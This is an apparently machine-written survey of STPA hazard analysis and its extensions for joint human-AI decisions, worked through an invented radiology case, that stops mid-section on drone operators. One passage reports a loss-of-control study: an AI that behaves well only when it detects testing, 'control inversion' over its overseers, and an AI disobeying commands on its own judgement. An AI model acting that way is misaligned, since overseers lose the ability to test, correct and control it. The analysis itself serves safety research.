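# Representing joint human-AI decisions in safety analysis: control structures and their alternatives

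## Control structures, and what deciding together involves

Hazard analysis is the branch of safety engineering that works out how a system could cause harm, ideally before anyone builds it. Analysts usually examine a model of the system rather than the system itself, and the model shapes what they notice. Most such models are diagrams with a set of questions attached. One common kind, the control structure, shows a system as controllers, the processes they control, and the commands and feedback that pass between them. It can represent a thermostat and a boiler, or a flight crew and an autopilot.

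People now also work with AI systems in ways that are harder to represent in a control structure. A doctor and a diagnostic system may exchange reasons, revise their positions in response, reach a verdict that neither started with, and decide along the way which of them places the order. Some engineers have extended the control structure to cover teams, while others use models based on functions, dependencies, networks or arguments.

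### Safety as a control problem

*Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) sets out the accident model behind the control structure. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, was reacting against the assumption that accidents happen because components fail, so that reliable components make a safe system. She grants that this was true of fairly simple electromechanical machines, but argues that it no longer holds in a system full of software and people.

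A 2012 landing in Moscow, described in Leveson and Thomas's (2018) handbook, shows what she means. A Tupolev aircraft touched down softly in a crosswind, so the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate. Without that signal, the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft on the ground, would not deploy. The pilots assumed the reversers would work as usual and ran the engines at high power to stop sooner. Instead, the engines drove the aircraft forward into a highway embankment. The switches, software and engines all worked as designed.

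Leveson's model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a matter of control. A system has to stay within certain constraints. For example, aircraft must keep a minimum distance apart, and a chemical plant must not release toxic substances. An accident happens when the enforcement of these constraints is inadequate. Control is defined broadly and includes interlocks, maintenance procedures, government regulations and the threat of a lawsuit. Component failure is still one cause of accidents among several.

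The basic unit of a control structure is a loop in which a controller sends control actions to a controlled process and receives feedback from it. The controller contains a process model, which holds its beliefs about the controlled process and its surroundings, and a control algorithm, which uses those beliefs to choose an action. For a human controller, engineers usually call these the mental model and the procedures or decision-making rules. Much of the scheme's explanatory power comes from the fact that the process model can be wrong. For example, a driver who believes the car is in Park when it is in Reverse can act sensibly on that belief and still hit someone.

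Real systems contain many control loops, which a control structure arranges vertically. Each controller has authority over whatever is directly below it in the diagram, with commands running down and feedback running up. An aircraft's automation sits between the crew, who control it, and the physical systems, which it controls. An arrow shows only that a channel exists, not that the recipient will obey. Air traffic controllers have authority over pilots, for example, but a pilot may refuse an instruction in order to keep the aircraft safe. A pilot who declares an emergency will get a response from air traffic controllers, but Leveson and Thomas say that triggering a response does not amount to control.

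### The four steps of STPA

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the hazard analysis method built on this model. Its four steps are easiest to follow with an example, and the handbook uses the braking of an aircraft after landing.

The analyst first lists losses, such as death or injury, and then hazards, which are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. One hazard is that an aircraft on the ground comes too close to other objects. A narrower version is that it slows down too little after landing. The analyst then inverts this hazard into a constraint that the aircraft must decelerate at no less than a stated rate within a stated time.

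Step two is to draw the control structure. The flight crew go at the top, an electronic brake control unit below them, and the wheel brakes at the bottom. The crew decide when the aircraft needs braking, arm the unit, monitor it, and switch it off if it malfunctions. The unit brakes automatically on landing (autobrake) and pulses the brakes in a skid. Wheel speeds and fault reports pass back up the structure as feedback.

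In the third step the analyst goes through the control actions and looks for unsafe ones. There are four ways for a command to be unsafe, and the autobrake's "brake" command illustrates all of them:

- The autobrake does not give it during the landing roll, although the crew have armed the unit.
- The autobrake gives it during a normal takeoff.
- The autobrake gives it too late after touchdown.
- The autobrake stops giving it before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed.

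Each entry in the resulting table lists a controller, a type of error, a command, the context that makes the command unsafe, and the hazard that follows. Leveson and Thomas describe the four types of error as a provably complete list of the ways a single command can go wrong.

In the last step, the engineers explain why control might fail, in causal accounts called loss scenarios. For example, the autobrake may give no command during the landing roll because its process model wrongly records the aircraft as stopped, which can happen when the wheel-speed signal drops to zero for a moment while the anti-skid function is working. The process model may also record the aircraft as still in the air because the wheels are hydroplaning on a wet runway and turning too slowly to register a landing. A second group of scenarios covers correct commands that have no effect, as when the unit commands braking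 but an actuator fails. The engineers analyze human controllers in the same way. A crew may leave a faulty unit switched on, for instance, because the operating procedures don't include switching it off when a fault light appears. From each scenario the engineers can derive a requirement or a design change.

### A scan, a radiologist and an AI system

The following invented case is simple enough to redraw in very different notations. A radiologist reads a chest scan and judges a small spot in the lung benign, probably an old scar. An AI system reads the same scan, flags the spot as a suspicious lesion, and recommends a biopsy because the edge is irregular and the spot looks larger than it did on a scan from the year before. The radiologist asks how the system measured the growth. She points out that the earlier scan used thicker slices, which makes a small change in size unreliable. The system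 withdraws the point about growth, keeps the one about the edge, and asks what in the image supports a scar. She looks again and finds less evidence for a scar than she had thought. They settle on a follow-up scan in three months.

The radiologist signs the follow-up order during the day, but at night the AI system may order the follow-up without her signature. The hospital's rules allow exceptions. The radiologist can reserve a particular case for herself before she goes home, and the system can hand a case back to her instead of ordering. A patient's cancer may grow because nobody followed it up in time, or a healthy patient may go through unnecessary scans and months of worry.

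### How this differs from supervision

In the braking example, the crew choose how the aircraft will brake, watch the braking and take over if it goes wrong. This is supervision, which Leveson and Thomas regard as typical of control in general. They say a supervisor monitors the entities below, has better information or ability with which to judge them, and steps in to protect a higher-level goal. Supervisors learn from feedback, but the crew cannot challenge the grounds for a wheel-speed reading and get an answer, and nothing the brake unit reports bears on whether they were right to want a short landing roll.

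The radiology case differs from this in several ways that need separate names. The names below are working labels, not terms from the STPA handbook.

*Shared deliberation* is an exchange of reasons between a person and an AI system that can change what either believes or aims at. In the radiologist's case, both sides' beliefs and aims change. The radiologist was deciding whether the patient could go home, and the system's recommendation was aimed at getting an immediate diagnosis, but they end up wanting to find out, at low risk, whether the spot grows. Under supervision, only one side sets the goal. A machine's "beliefs" here need mean no more than STPA's process model does, namely a stored or computed state on which the outputs depend. Because the exchange must be able to change beliefs or aims, a system that prints an explanation but would print the same recommendation whatever the radiologist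 replied is not deliberating, though it may look much like one that is on the screen.

*Joint judgement* is a verdict that depends on both parties' assessments and that nobody can credit to one of them alone. A rough test is whether removing either assessment would change the verdict. For example, a radiologist alone would have sent a patient home and an AI system alone would have recommended a biopsy, but together they arrive at a follow-up scan. The verdict is still joint if the radiologist signs it, because the signature records who authorised the scan, not how the verdict was reached. Under supervision, the verdict normally traces back to one side, since the supervisor either lets the machine's output stand or overrides it. The line is blurred, though, because a supervisor who lets an output stand has also judged it. A radiologist who reads the system's reasons closely and then signs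 without comment is near the border between the two.

*Negotiated authority* is a right to decide or act that the parties settle or change between themselves during the work. For example, if the radiologist and the system are still in disagreement when her shift ends, they may work out whether she will reserve the case or leave the order to the system. The night rule alone is not negotiated authority, because the hospital wrote it in advance and it takes effect at a set time. Nor is a supervisor's power to intervene, which exists from the start and can be used without anyone's agreement. The night arrangement can also create an authority-responsibility mismatch, in which one agent is allowed to perform an action and another is responsible for its outcome.

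Any of these can occur without the others. The radiologist might argue with the system for ten minutes and then decide on her original grounds, which is deliberation without a joint judgement. A hospital that averages a doctor's risk score with a machine's gets a joint judgement without any exchange of reasons. Two parties can also agree to pass a task back and forth without discussing its merits. An analyst who calls all of this "collaboration" is likely to miss that the failures differ. In deliberation, a poor argument may persuade. With a joint judgement, each party may leave the checking to the other. With authority, both parties may order the same scan, or neither may order it.

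People and AI systems already routinely work together in some form at the companies that build these systems. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) tracks the share of the company's AI research and development that AI performs. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that in August the company's model Claude "led" 26% of that work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Both companies measured themselves, and they counted supervision and interventions, so their figures don't show how often people and machines exchange reasons.

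### What a notation can express, and what its procedure prompts

What a method of analysis can express is easily confused with what it prompts analysts to ask. Its notation can express a fact if an analyst who already has that fact in mind can write it down so that another reader will understand it. Its procedure prompts a question about a fact if following the steps leads an analyst to ask about it without having thought of it beforehand. For example, ordinary English can express everything in the radiology case but doesn't prompt an analyst to ask about any of it, while a pilot's checklist is good at making people ask questions but nearly useless as a description of an aircraft.

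Leveson and Thomas allow an STPA control structure to include controllers at the same level, with neither in charge of the other and horizontal arrows for what passes between them. They classify every arrow as a control action, feedback or other information. An analyst can therefore represent part of a joint decision by drawing the radiologist and the AI system side by side and labelling the arrow between them "reasons for suspecting a lesion".

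If the analyst has marked the arrow as a control action, they check it in step three for the four types of error. If they have marked it as feedback or other information, it comes up only in step four, when they ask why a controller's process model was wrong. Leveson and Thomas think a wrong label usually does little harm, because an analyst who mistakes a command for feedback will overlook it in step three but find the same scenario in step four as missing or delayed feedback. This is convincing for a signal that either arrives or does not, but less clearly so for an argument, which can arrive on time, contain nothing false and still mislead. The closest prompt in step four concerns a controller that receives correct information and misinterprets it.

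The two questions also need different evidence. An analyst can check whether a notation can express a joint judgement by trying to draw the case, but learning what a procedure prompts requires seeing what analysts find when they use it, preferably on a system whose dangers they do not already know. Leveson and Thomas report comparisons in which STPA found every scenario that older methods such as fault tree analysis had found, and many more. In some comparisons, the system had had a real accident that the analysts did not know about, and only STPA found its cause. This is the right sort of evidence about prompting, though it comes from the method's own proponents and the rival methods search mainly for failures and deviations. It does not settle how STPA performs on decisions that people and machines reach together.

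The repairs also differ. A notation that cannot express something needs a new symbol, while a procedure that fails to prompt analysts to consider something needs a new question, and improving the diagram will not add one.

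## What a standard control structure shows of a joint decision

An analyst applying STPA to the radiology case starts from its two losses: a cancer that nobody follows up in time, and a healthy patient's needless scans and worry. The matching hazards are that a patient with a suspicious spot goes without timely follow-up, and that a patient without disease enters a course of tests. The patient's care, meaning the scans, biopsies and appointments that the hospital arranges, goes at the bottom of the control structure, and the radiologist goes above it. The AI system's place is less obvious, because an analyst can defend at least three positions, each leading to different unsafe control actions.

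### The AI system as a sensor

In the simplest diagram, the radiologist is the only controller. She orders scans and biopsies or sends patients home. The AI system is on the feedback path with the scanner and produces a report on the state of the lung. A hospital that bought the system as a detection aid would probably draw it this way.

All the unsafe control actions in step three are then hers. She may order no follow-up for a spot that is cancer, order a biopsy of a scar, order the follow-up too late, or end a series of repeat scans too soon. In step four, the analyst finds many of the causes in the report. The system may miss the spot, or flag it after the patient has gone home. It may also report growth that comes only from the change in slice thickness. An analyst can find that last scenario without special insight, because *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024), a tutorial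 by the co-author of the STPA handbook, lists measurement inaccuracy as a cause of bad feedback.

However, no arrow runs from the radiologist to the system, so her objection about the slices cannot appear. When the system drops its claim of growth, it looks like an instrument whose reading has changed for no reason. The structure therefore cannot show whether the system gives way only to good objections, which would make it useful, or to any confident objection, in which case it only repeats the radiologist's own opinion. The night orders are also missing, because the structure treats the system as a sensor, and a sensor cannot give orders.

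### The AI system as a subordinate controller

Placing the AI system between the radiologist and the patient's care adds the night orders back to the control structure. The system now has its own control action, "order follow-up", and the radiologist controls the system by reserving cases. She receives its recommendations and reasons as feedback. The table applies the four types of error to one control action by the radiologist and one by the system.

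| Type of error | AI system: "order follow-up" | Radiologist: "reserve the case" |
|---|---|---|
| Not giving the command | The system orders nothing overnight for a suspicious spot | She leaves the system a case whose growth measurement she knows to be unreliable |
| Giving it | The system orders repeat scans for an obvious scar | She reserves an urgent case just before a week's leave |
| Wrong time | The system places the order weeks after the scan | She reserves the case after the system has placed an order |
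| Wrong duration | The system ends a series of scans after one reassuring result | She keeps a case reserved after she has stopped working on it |

Suppose nobody orders the follow-up. In one loss scenario, the system's process model records the case as reserved, so the system waits for the radiologist. She thinks the reservation lapsed when her shift ended, so she assumes the system has placed the order. Both act reasonably given their process models. STPA is good at finding such scenarios because analysts look for flawed process models in step four.

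Messages that travel upwards are harder to classify. When the system hands a case back at night, it gives the radiologist a task. An analyst who sees an upward arrow will probably label it feedback, and so never ask in step three what happens if the system fails to hand back a case it cannot judge. The system's question about what evidence supports a scar fits even less well. Feedback informs controllers about what they control, but this question is about the radiologist's own reading of the image. The analysis might show that the radiologist had overlooked something, but not that the system made her look again.

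### The AI system as a peer

The remaining option is to draw the radiologist and the system side by side, each with an arrow to the patient's care and with horizontal arrows between them. Of the options, this comes closest to showing their conversation. The standard step-four diagram, which Thomas reproduces, already includes a second controller and two labels that apply directly, "conflicting control actions" and "missing or wrong communication with another controller". An analyst using these labels will ask whether the radiologist could order a biopsy while the system orders a three-month scan, and whether she can see the system's order before she adds her own.

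The analyst can also record double and missing orders in step three by writing the other party's behaviour into the context, as in "the radiologist does not order a follow-up when the system has not ordered one". But the analyst considers one command at a time and has to think of such combinations without help from the method.

Drawing the radiologist and the system as peers leaves out the hierarchy between them. During the day, no order goes out without the radiologist's signature, but the diagram does not show this. It also does not show where the joint decision is made. The radiologist and the system settle on three months together, but the diagram shows two controllers, either of which could have sent the order.

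### The same problem in PHASE

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) adapted STPA to systems built on machine learning and faced the problem of where to put the AI. They worked through three cases and used what they learned to write a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems).

Their case closest to the radiologist's is an early warning system under development in the Netherlands. A linear regression model estimates how likely a premature baby is to develop late-onset sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before any clinician suspects it. The clinician makes the final decision. Whether the warning counted as feedback or as a control action depended on the hospital's rules. The warning is feedback if clinicians may ignore it. If the hospital requires them to act on it, the warning is a control action that constrains what they do, and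 the model becomes a controller above them, even though its official role is decision support.

In one of the other two cases, a reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns by trial and error, sets insulin doses for diabetic patients without a person in the loop. In the other, artists use image generators for storyboards. Rismani and colleagues drew nine control diagrams for the three cases, with separate diagrams for stages such as data collection, model development and use. They tell analysts to treat an AI system's role as changing with context, which would mean drawing the radiology system differently by day and by night.

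Rismani and colleagues found that step three needed little change, although whether an action came too early or lasted too long often depended more on social circumstances than on technical timing. Some unsafe control actions came from poor communication, mostly between groups of people, as when developers receive incomplete safety requirements. The main scenario between clinician and model was that a doctor does not understand the reason for an alarm and orders the wrong test. Rismani and colleagues point out that someone auditing only the model could find its accuracy acceptable and miss this problem. This is a good reason to analyse the doctor and the model together.

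The sepsis case involves no deliberation, because a linear regression model cannot respond to objections. The lead author carried out the analyses and checked the hazards against the literature and with experts. This shows that STPA can be adapted to such systems, but leaves open whether it finds more than another method would. Rismani and colleagues also concede that framing interaction as control and feedback limits how well an analysis can capture "collaborative decision-making and social influence between agents".

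### Arrows, hierarchy, process models and the four types of error

Redrawing the diagram as roles change will not help if its elements cannot represent what happened. The elements differ in how well they can represent shared deliberation, joint judgement and negotiated authority.

An arrow labelled "reasons" would look the same for the radiologist's conversation and for one in which neither party changed position. To tell the two apart, an analyst has to record what each message was a reason for and what became of that reason, for instance that an objection defeated the growth claim while the claim about the edge survived. A long label could hold this information, but no step of STPA uses it. A joint verdict is even harder to represent, because no arrow carries the verdict itself, only an order that leaves from one box. A control structure represents negotiated authority better, because "reserve"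 and "hand back" are ordinary messages, though they have the unusual effect of changing who may use the other arrows.

In a standard control structure, vertical position represents authority, which works for any given moment. An analyst can draw one diagram for the day, another for the night, and another for the cases that the radiologist has reserved. None of these diagrams shows the negotiation that decides which one applies. If the radiologist and the system each act as if the other has the case, the failure occurs in the transition between diagrams. An analyst could put the hospital above both of them and give it the command "assign the case", but this would replace the negotiation with an allocation from above. The hierarchy is also of little use for representing deliberation. It shows who may give orders but not whose argument was better, and a diagram with the radiologist on top may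 suggest that hers was.

The process model is more helpful. An analyst can record in it that the radiologist became less sure of a scar and that the system dropped its belief in growth, and can ask whether each change was correct. The change of aims is harder to place because an aim is not a belief about the patient, so it has to go into the control algorithm. The diagram also has two separate process models and no place for what the parties worked out together.

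The four types of error apply to a jointly decided order as they do to any other. If three months is too long to wait, "too late" covers it, whoever chose the date. This is a considerable strength, because a bad joint decision will usually appear in the table as a bad command. But to call an order unsafe, the analyst has to supply a context such as "when the spot is malignant", and nobody in the reading room yet knows whether it is. The radiologist and the system are deciding how much evidence justifies a biopsy. They could lead each other to require too much and then apply that standard consistently, and the table would list the missed biopsies without recording that the standard had changed. When authority is negotiated, the analyst can apply the four types only after writing a command to apply them to, such as "reserve the case" in the table above.

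### Opening up the human controller

Basic STPA models a human controller in much the same way as a brake unit, with a model of the process and a way of choosing actions. Several engineers have found this too simple. Montes (2016), in *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing*, argued that analysts need more guidance on how people contribute to accidents, and added a refined process model, basic facts of human engineering and the influence of the organisation.

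The extension that matters most here is *Engineering for Humans* (2017), which Megan France developed at MIT. It divides the human controller's reasoning into three parts, and the analyst works back through them from an unsafe control action:

- *Action selection* is how the person came to choose that action, including what they were trying to achieve and which alternatives they saw.
- *Mental models* are what the person believed about the current state of the process, about how the process behaves, and about the environment.
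- *Mental model updates* are how those beliefs arose, and why new information did or did not change them.

Suppose the radiologist sends home a patient who has cancer. A basic analysis might stop at "she wrongly believes the spot is benign". With France's categories, the analyst also asks about behaviour, and finds that she may underestimate how fast such spots grow. Asking about the environment may reveal that she expects the patient's family doctor to arrange another scan anyway. These beliefs need different remedies, because a sharper image of the spot's edge would not correct her expectation about the family doctor.

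In *A System Safety Assessment of an Unmanned, Solar-Powered Stratospheric Aircraft*, Stoll (2020) tried the extension on an aircraft project at the German Aerospace Center. He listed the variables in a safety pilot's mental model, then the flaws in that model that could explain individual unsafe control actions. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems*, Harrington (2025) built on France's work to cover managers and others above the operator, and wrote scenario templates for analysts without training in human factors. Harrington's version would include the hospital manager who wrote the night rule, who may also have wrong beliefs about what the AI system can do.

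Thomas gives a similar model for any controller, human or machine, and applies the four types of error to beliefs as well as commands. A belief may fail to change when it should, change wrongly because of some input, change too late, or stop changing too soon. These types are useful for examining deliberation. For example, the radiologist might stop reconsidering as soon as the system concedes the point about growth, although its point about the edge still stands.

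### When each party models the other

The same questions extend to what each party believes about the other. The radiologist has a mental model of the AI system, and its outputs may depend on a model of her. She may think that it withdrew the growth claim because it rechecked the measurement, when it actually withdraws any claim that a doctor disputes. Because she seems to have won the argument, she then trusts the rest of her reading more than she should. The system, meanwhile, may treat her as an expert on slice thickness and never repeat the measurement, so each relies on a check that the other did not make.

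France's category of process behaviour leads an analyst towards this problem. If the process includes an AI partner that can respond to a challenge, the analyst should ask what the radiologist believes about how it responds. Applying the same question to the AI system means adapting a method built for human controllers, but Thomas's general model makes this fairly easy. The analyst then has a list of flawed beliefs for each party, but still has to notice that a belief on one list contributes to a belief on the other.

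In work on loss of control, an AI system's model of its user is more worrying. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses the control structure to sort the ways in which people could lose control of AI. In its basic loop, a human controller, such as the staff of a company that provides an AI service, controls a process that contains the AI. For each part of the loop, the paper lists the features of AI that could undermine it. For instance, the controller may overestimate or underestimate the AI's ability, or may not realise that it behaves well only when it detects a test. An AI with a model of its controller could cause what the paper calls control inversion, in which the AI comes to control the people above it. In the radiology case, though, the system needs some model of the radiologist just to ask her a sensible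 question, and whether that model is a danger depends on what the system does with it.

Barrett and colleagues also think that the difference in speed between people and AI could make errors of timing and duration particularly hard to prevent. When feedback arrives too fast for a person to react, the controller has to act on predictions, which may be poor for a complex, fast system. A radiology system might order follow-ups for a hundred patients before the radiologist had looked at one, so she could raise a reservation seconds too late. A similar problem, which Barrett and colleagues do not discuss, could arise when she argues with the system. It can produce reasons faster than she can weigh them, and she may concede because she has run out of time.

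In one of their loss scenarios, the AI understands the intended aims better than its controller does, recognises that obeying a command would put the system in a hazardous state, and does not obey. They list this alongside cases in which the AI pursues goals of its own. This classification is reasonable, since a controller whose commands have no effect has lost control even if the result is good. But a radiology system that objected to an order and then waited for an answer would be neither obeying nor disobeying. The analyst could record its objection only as feedback, which is also how a fault light would be recorded.

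Barrett and colleagues exclude AI that assists a human controller, controllers made up of people and AI together, and systems with no single controller. They demonstrate their scheme on a case of high-speed supervision, an imagined intelligence agency whose AI agents search chat messages for bomb threats.

### Can deliberation be redrawn as control?

Defenders of the standard control structure can point out that it excludes little. Leveson and Thomas count culture, insurance and even self-interest as controls, so an argument that changes a colleague's mind is not an unusual form of influence to include. An analyst can draw the argument as a control action if it binds the recipient, as feedback if it reports on the process, and otherwise as communication.

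They can add that the prompts cover more than the two labels about conflicting commands and faulty communication. Thomas sorts loss scenarios into four classes according to where control breaks down: the controller acts unsafely on adequate information, the information is inadequate, a safe command goes wrong on its way to the process, or the process does something dangerous that nobody commanded. When the information was adequate, the analyst asks why the controller would make this decision. Possible answers include contradictory inputs, an input from another controller, and the controller's "responsibilities", which for Thomas include desired end states. Responsibilities can be fixed in the design, arrive as a command in real time, or be adaptive, meaning that the controller develops and changes them as needed. An STPA analysis can therefore consider an aim that changes during the work.

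*Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) gives an example in which ordinary STPA catches a failure between a person and a machine. An automated controller proposes plans for a fleet of drones, and an operator approves them. One unsafe control action is approving a plan too late, when it no longer serves the mission. The analysis attributes this to the automated controller revising its plans so often that the operator never finishes reviewing them.

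The defenders also argue that naming one owner for each action is itself a safeguard. STPA requires every control action to come from a controller in the diagram. Rismani and colleagues found this valuable in the sepsis case, where they had to settle whether the clinician could ignore the warning or had to act on it before they could complete the diagram. They could then trace a misdiagnosis to a gap in the training data, a fault in the model or a clinician's misunderstanding. Clear ownership matters more when a decision is joint, because each party may leave the checking to the other. A radiologist who knows that the order is hers has a reason to look again before she signs. Published AI safety frameworks do leave some actions without an owner.

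Critics can accept nearly all of this and still object to the procedure, because its prompts concern one controller's action at a time. Suppose the three-month scan comes too late because the cancer is growing fast. An analyst using Thomas's prompts asks why the radiologist ordered it, and finds that she misjudged the spot, that the system's input contributed to the error, and perhaps that her aim had changed. No prompt leads the analyst to ask whether the conversation changed her aim from "find out what this is" to "find out whether it grows", or whether the reasons for the change justified it. The drone example does not answer this objection, because the problem there is the pace of the revisions, which the analysts could have found without knowing what any of the plans contained.

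Ownership has its own weakness, because the owner of the last action can easily be held responsible for everything that led up to it. Harrington recounts a 2017 case in a Tennessee hospital, where a nurse gave a patient vecuronium instead of the sedative Versed, and the patient died. The unit was badly understaffed, and the nurse was filling in with less experience of radiology work than a specialist. The nurse faced criminal charges, while the managers responsible for the staffing did not face the same scrutiny. Harrington's answer is a better hazard analysis that includes the managers, which STPA can provide. Still, the radiologist's signature on a joint verdict does not show which of the two assessments was wrong. At night, when the system places the order, naming the system as the owner does not settle who is accountable for the result.

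The defenders are mostly right that the notation can express a joint decision, given enough arrows and long enough labels. The critics have the better case about what the procedure prompts analysts to consider, though Thomas's newer questions partly address their criticism. He reports that over eight years of trials his approach has always found previously overlooked loss scenarios. This counts in STPA's favour, but it also supports the critics' point about prompting, because he mainly changed the questions rather than the diagram.

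Leveson herself provides some of the critics' best support. With her co-authors, she contrasts supervision with collaborative control, in which the parties establish roles, change authorities and think as a team. Kopeikin and colleagues say that STAMP does not fully define such interactions and that STPA "needs more guidance to systematically handle" them. They examined 101 interactions described in the aerospace literature, a sample they do not claim is representative, and found that systems not yet in service involved more complex interactions than those already flying. They still keep the control structure as the foundation and add nine kinds of team interaction to it.

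## Adding coordination between decision-makers to STPA

Six years before Kopeikin and colleagues extended STPA to teams, Johnson's MIT doctoral thesis, *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination*, addressed the narrower problem of decision-makers whose actions have to fit together. STAMP already included this problem, since the classification of accident causes in Leveson's book has a heading for coordination and communication among controllers. But Johnson argued that existing methods gave analysts little guidance on how to investigate it. His method, STPA-Coordination, keeps the control structure and adds steps for working out how poor coordination leads to unsafe control.

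### What counts as coordination

Johnson holds that safety depends partly on coordination wherever decision-makers are interdependent. The radiologist and the AI system are interdependent because the right action for one depends on what the other does. For example, a follow-up order is sensible only if nobody has already placed one.

In *Integrating STPA-Coordination Into SysML Using RAAML*, Pennington, Johnson and colleagues (2024) warn against treating coordination and communication as the same thing. The radiologist and the system could exchange many messages and still both order the scan, but the hospital's night rule prevents most double orders without either of them sending a message.

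To help analysts find weak points, Johnson distinguishes four cases of flawed coordination and breaks coordination into nine elements, including communication, predictability, common understanding, authority and responsibility, and group decision-making. An analyst can use the elements as a checklist, asking whether the parties have each one and what could happen if they don't.

Johnson tried STPA-Coordination on bringing unmanned aircraft into military and civil flight operations, and compared his results with an official functional hazard analysis, which examines what happens when a system's functions fail. His method gave additional insight into hazardous coordination and led to further recommendations. He also built a version for investigating accidents and applied it to a 2003 friendly-fire incident in Iraq involving a Patriot missile. Compared with the official investigation reports,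 this version helped him identify influences on the accident and make recommendations. Johnson calls the results of both studies promising, which seems fair. However, he compared the method with official analyses rather than with ordinary STPA, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the coordination elements rather than STPA itself.

### The procedure in the reading room

In *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026) set out STPA-Coordination in the same four steps as ordinary STPA. But the analyst considers the nine elements when looking for unsafe control actions, then writes loss scenarios about coordination and derives design constraints from them.

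In the radiology case, the losses and hazards can stay the same, because a patient whose cancer nobody follows up is in danger whatever the reason. In step two, the analyst has to decide which relationships in the control structure need coordination. These can be vertical, between a controller and its subordinate, as well as between peers. *Safety-driven Concept Development using System Theoretic Process Analysis Extended for Coordination* (Matarazzo, 2025) applied the method to a vertical relationship in an autonomous space system and derived 139 design constraints. An analyst can therefore examine how the radiologist and the AI system coordinate without first settling whether the system is her subordinate or her peer.

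Suppose that in step three the analyst identifies this unsafe control action: the system orders a follow-up scan that cannot show whether the spot has grown. In step four, the analyst considers whether a problem with each element could explain it. One possible explanation is a gap in common understanding. The radiologist and the system agree on "a follow-up scan in three months", and because they have just argued about slice thickness, she assumes the new scan will use thin slices. The system orders the hospital's routine scan, which uses thick ones, so three months later nobody can measure the growth reliably. The analyst can turn this scenario into a constraint that every follow-up order must state the slice thickness and the earlier scan it will be compared with.

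An analyst could have reached the same scenario with ordinary STPA by asking what the system wrongly believed. Its belief about the patient was correct, as was hers, but each misunderstood what the other meant. The element directs the analyst to that misunderstanding.

The other elements raise different problems:

- *Communication.* The radiologist and the system can talk during the day, but at night the system may hand back a case when nobody is there to receive it. If she starts a fortnight's holiday the next morning, the message may sit unread while the cancer grows.
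- *Predictability.* The radiologist leaves a difficult case unreserved because she expects the system to hand it back. She has no good way of knowing which cases it finds difficult, and it orders a three-month scan for a patient she would have sent for a biopsy.
- *Authority and responsibility.* The hospital's rules say who may place an order, but they don't say what a remark in conversation counts as. As she leaves, the radiologist says "three months, then" and means it as an instruction for the night. The system treats it as an opinion about a case that still awaits her signature, and nobody orders the scan.
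- *Group decision-making.* The pair have a way of deciding when they agree, since they talk until they reach a verdict and she signs the order. They have no settled way of closing a disagreement. If they still disagree at the end of her shift, each may treat the case as undecided and wait for the other.

Researchers who study coordination in general also ask whether the parties perceive the same objects. The radiologist and the system both have the same scan, but she may also have read in the patient's notes about an old infection that often leaves scars. If the system receives only images, some of their disagreement comes from evidence that only she has, and more argument about the edge of the spot will not resolve that part.

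### Autonomous wingmen

Most published uses of STPA-Coordination come from defence. Pennington (2024) wrote *A Model-Based and System-Theoretic Approach*, a master's thesis, at the US Air Force Institute of Technology under Johnson's supervision. The thesis applied the method to the Loyal Wingman concept, in which autonomous aircraft fly alongside piloted ones. It analysed an air combat mission in which human and autonomous wingmen have to coordinate safely, to shape the design of the team rather than to study crews at work.

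The analysis yielded 290 loss scenarios and causal factors, from which Pennington derived 83 design considerations. This gives designers a lot of material and shows that the method can be completed on a complicated case. The totals do not show how many of the scenarios ordinary STPA would have missed, or how many describe dangers that would matter in flight.

Pennington carried out the analysis in SysML, a standard language for modelling systems, using an add-on for safety analysis called RAAML. The add-on's guidance on STPA was only six pages long, and Pennington proposed changes so that it could also handle coordination. In their presentation on the same use case, Pennington and colleagues list traceability among the benefits of this approach. In a connected model, an engineer can trace a design consideration back to the scenario that led to it. Traceability improves the record of an analysis,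 but analysts still have to think of the scenarios.

The modelling took 54 hours. Pennington and colleagues suggest that the analyst may have become faster with practice between the first two steps, but that the later steps required more creativity and more knowledge of the system. One would expect this if the elements work as prompts. An analyst can use "predictability" to decide where to look, but must know how wingmen fly, or how radiologists use their reserve button, to say what would go wrong there.

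The same four researchers brought the method to a wider audience of safety researchers with *Engineering safe human-autonomy teaming using STPA-coordination* (Pennington, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), published in the journal *Safety Science*. Stensrud and colleagues cite this article as evidence that the method is useful for modelling complex interactions between people and AI agents, and say they built on it in their own study of drone operators.

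### Drone operators in the Valkyrie programme

Unlike Pennington, Stensrud and colleagues could observe people. They work at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, which trains and certifies operators for a drone swarm called Valkyrie. The five-day course includes a day and a half in the classroom, a day in a simulator and two and a half days of flying. Operators manage up to three drones and alternate between two roles. The mission operator assigns tasks and watches what the drones find, while the vehicle operator handles launch, landing and batteries.

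The drones can autonomously avoid collisions, land precisely and carry out surveillance, and a fallback module makes decisions when, for example, the radio link fails. Operators use the same interface in simulation and in flight, and can switch between manual, autonomous and mixed modes.

Stensrud and colleagues collected voice logs, system messages, observers' notes and instructors' debriefs. Their analysis centres on two sessions held on 1 February 2024. Strong gusts interrupted one, and the operators completed the other in poor visibility under low cloud. In both, the operators followed the syllabus and the operating guidelines, so rule-breaking alone does not explain the problems that came up.

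One problem was role ambiguity. Operators sometimes could not tell whether a message was a command or a colleague's suggestion, particularly when switching roles. This delayed tasks and left people with mismatched expectations of one another. The radiologist's "three months, then" could cause the same confusion.

Misaligned intent between operators and drones had less to do with who was in charge. The fallback procedures worked reliably when a link dropped or a battery ran low, but operators were unsure which sensors the drones would prioritize and whether a drone would continue its assigned task. As in the Moscow landing, the equipment could do what its designers intended while the people using it expected something else. Voice alerts announcing each new detection helped up to a point, but with several drones in the air they sometimes overwhelmed operators, who then missed cues or responded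 late.

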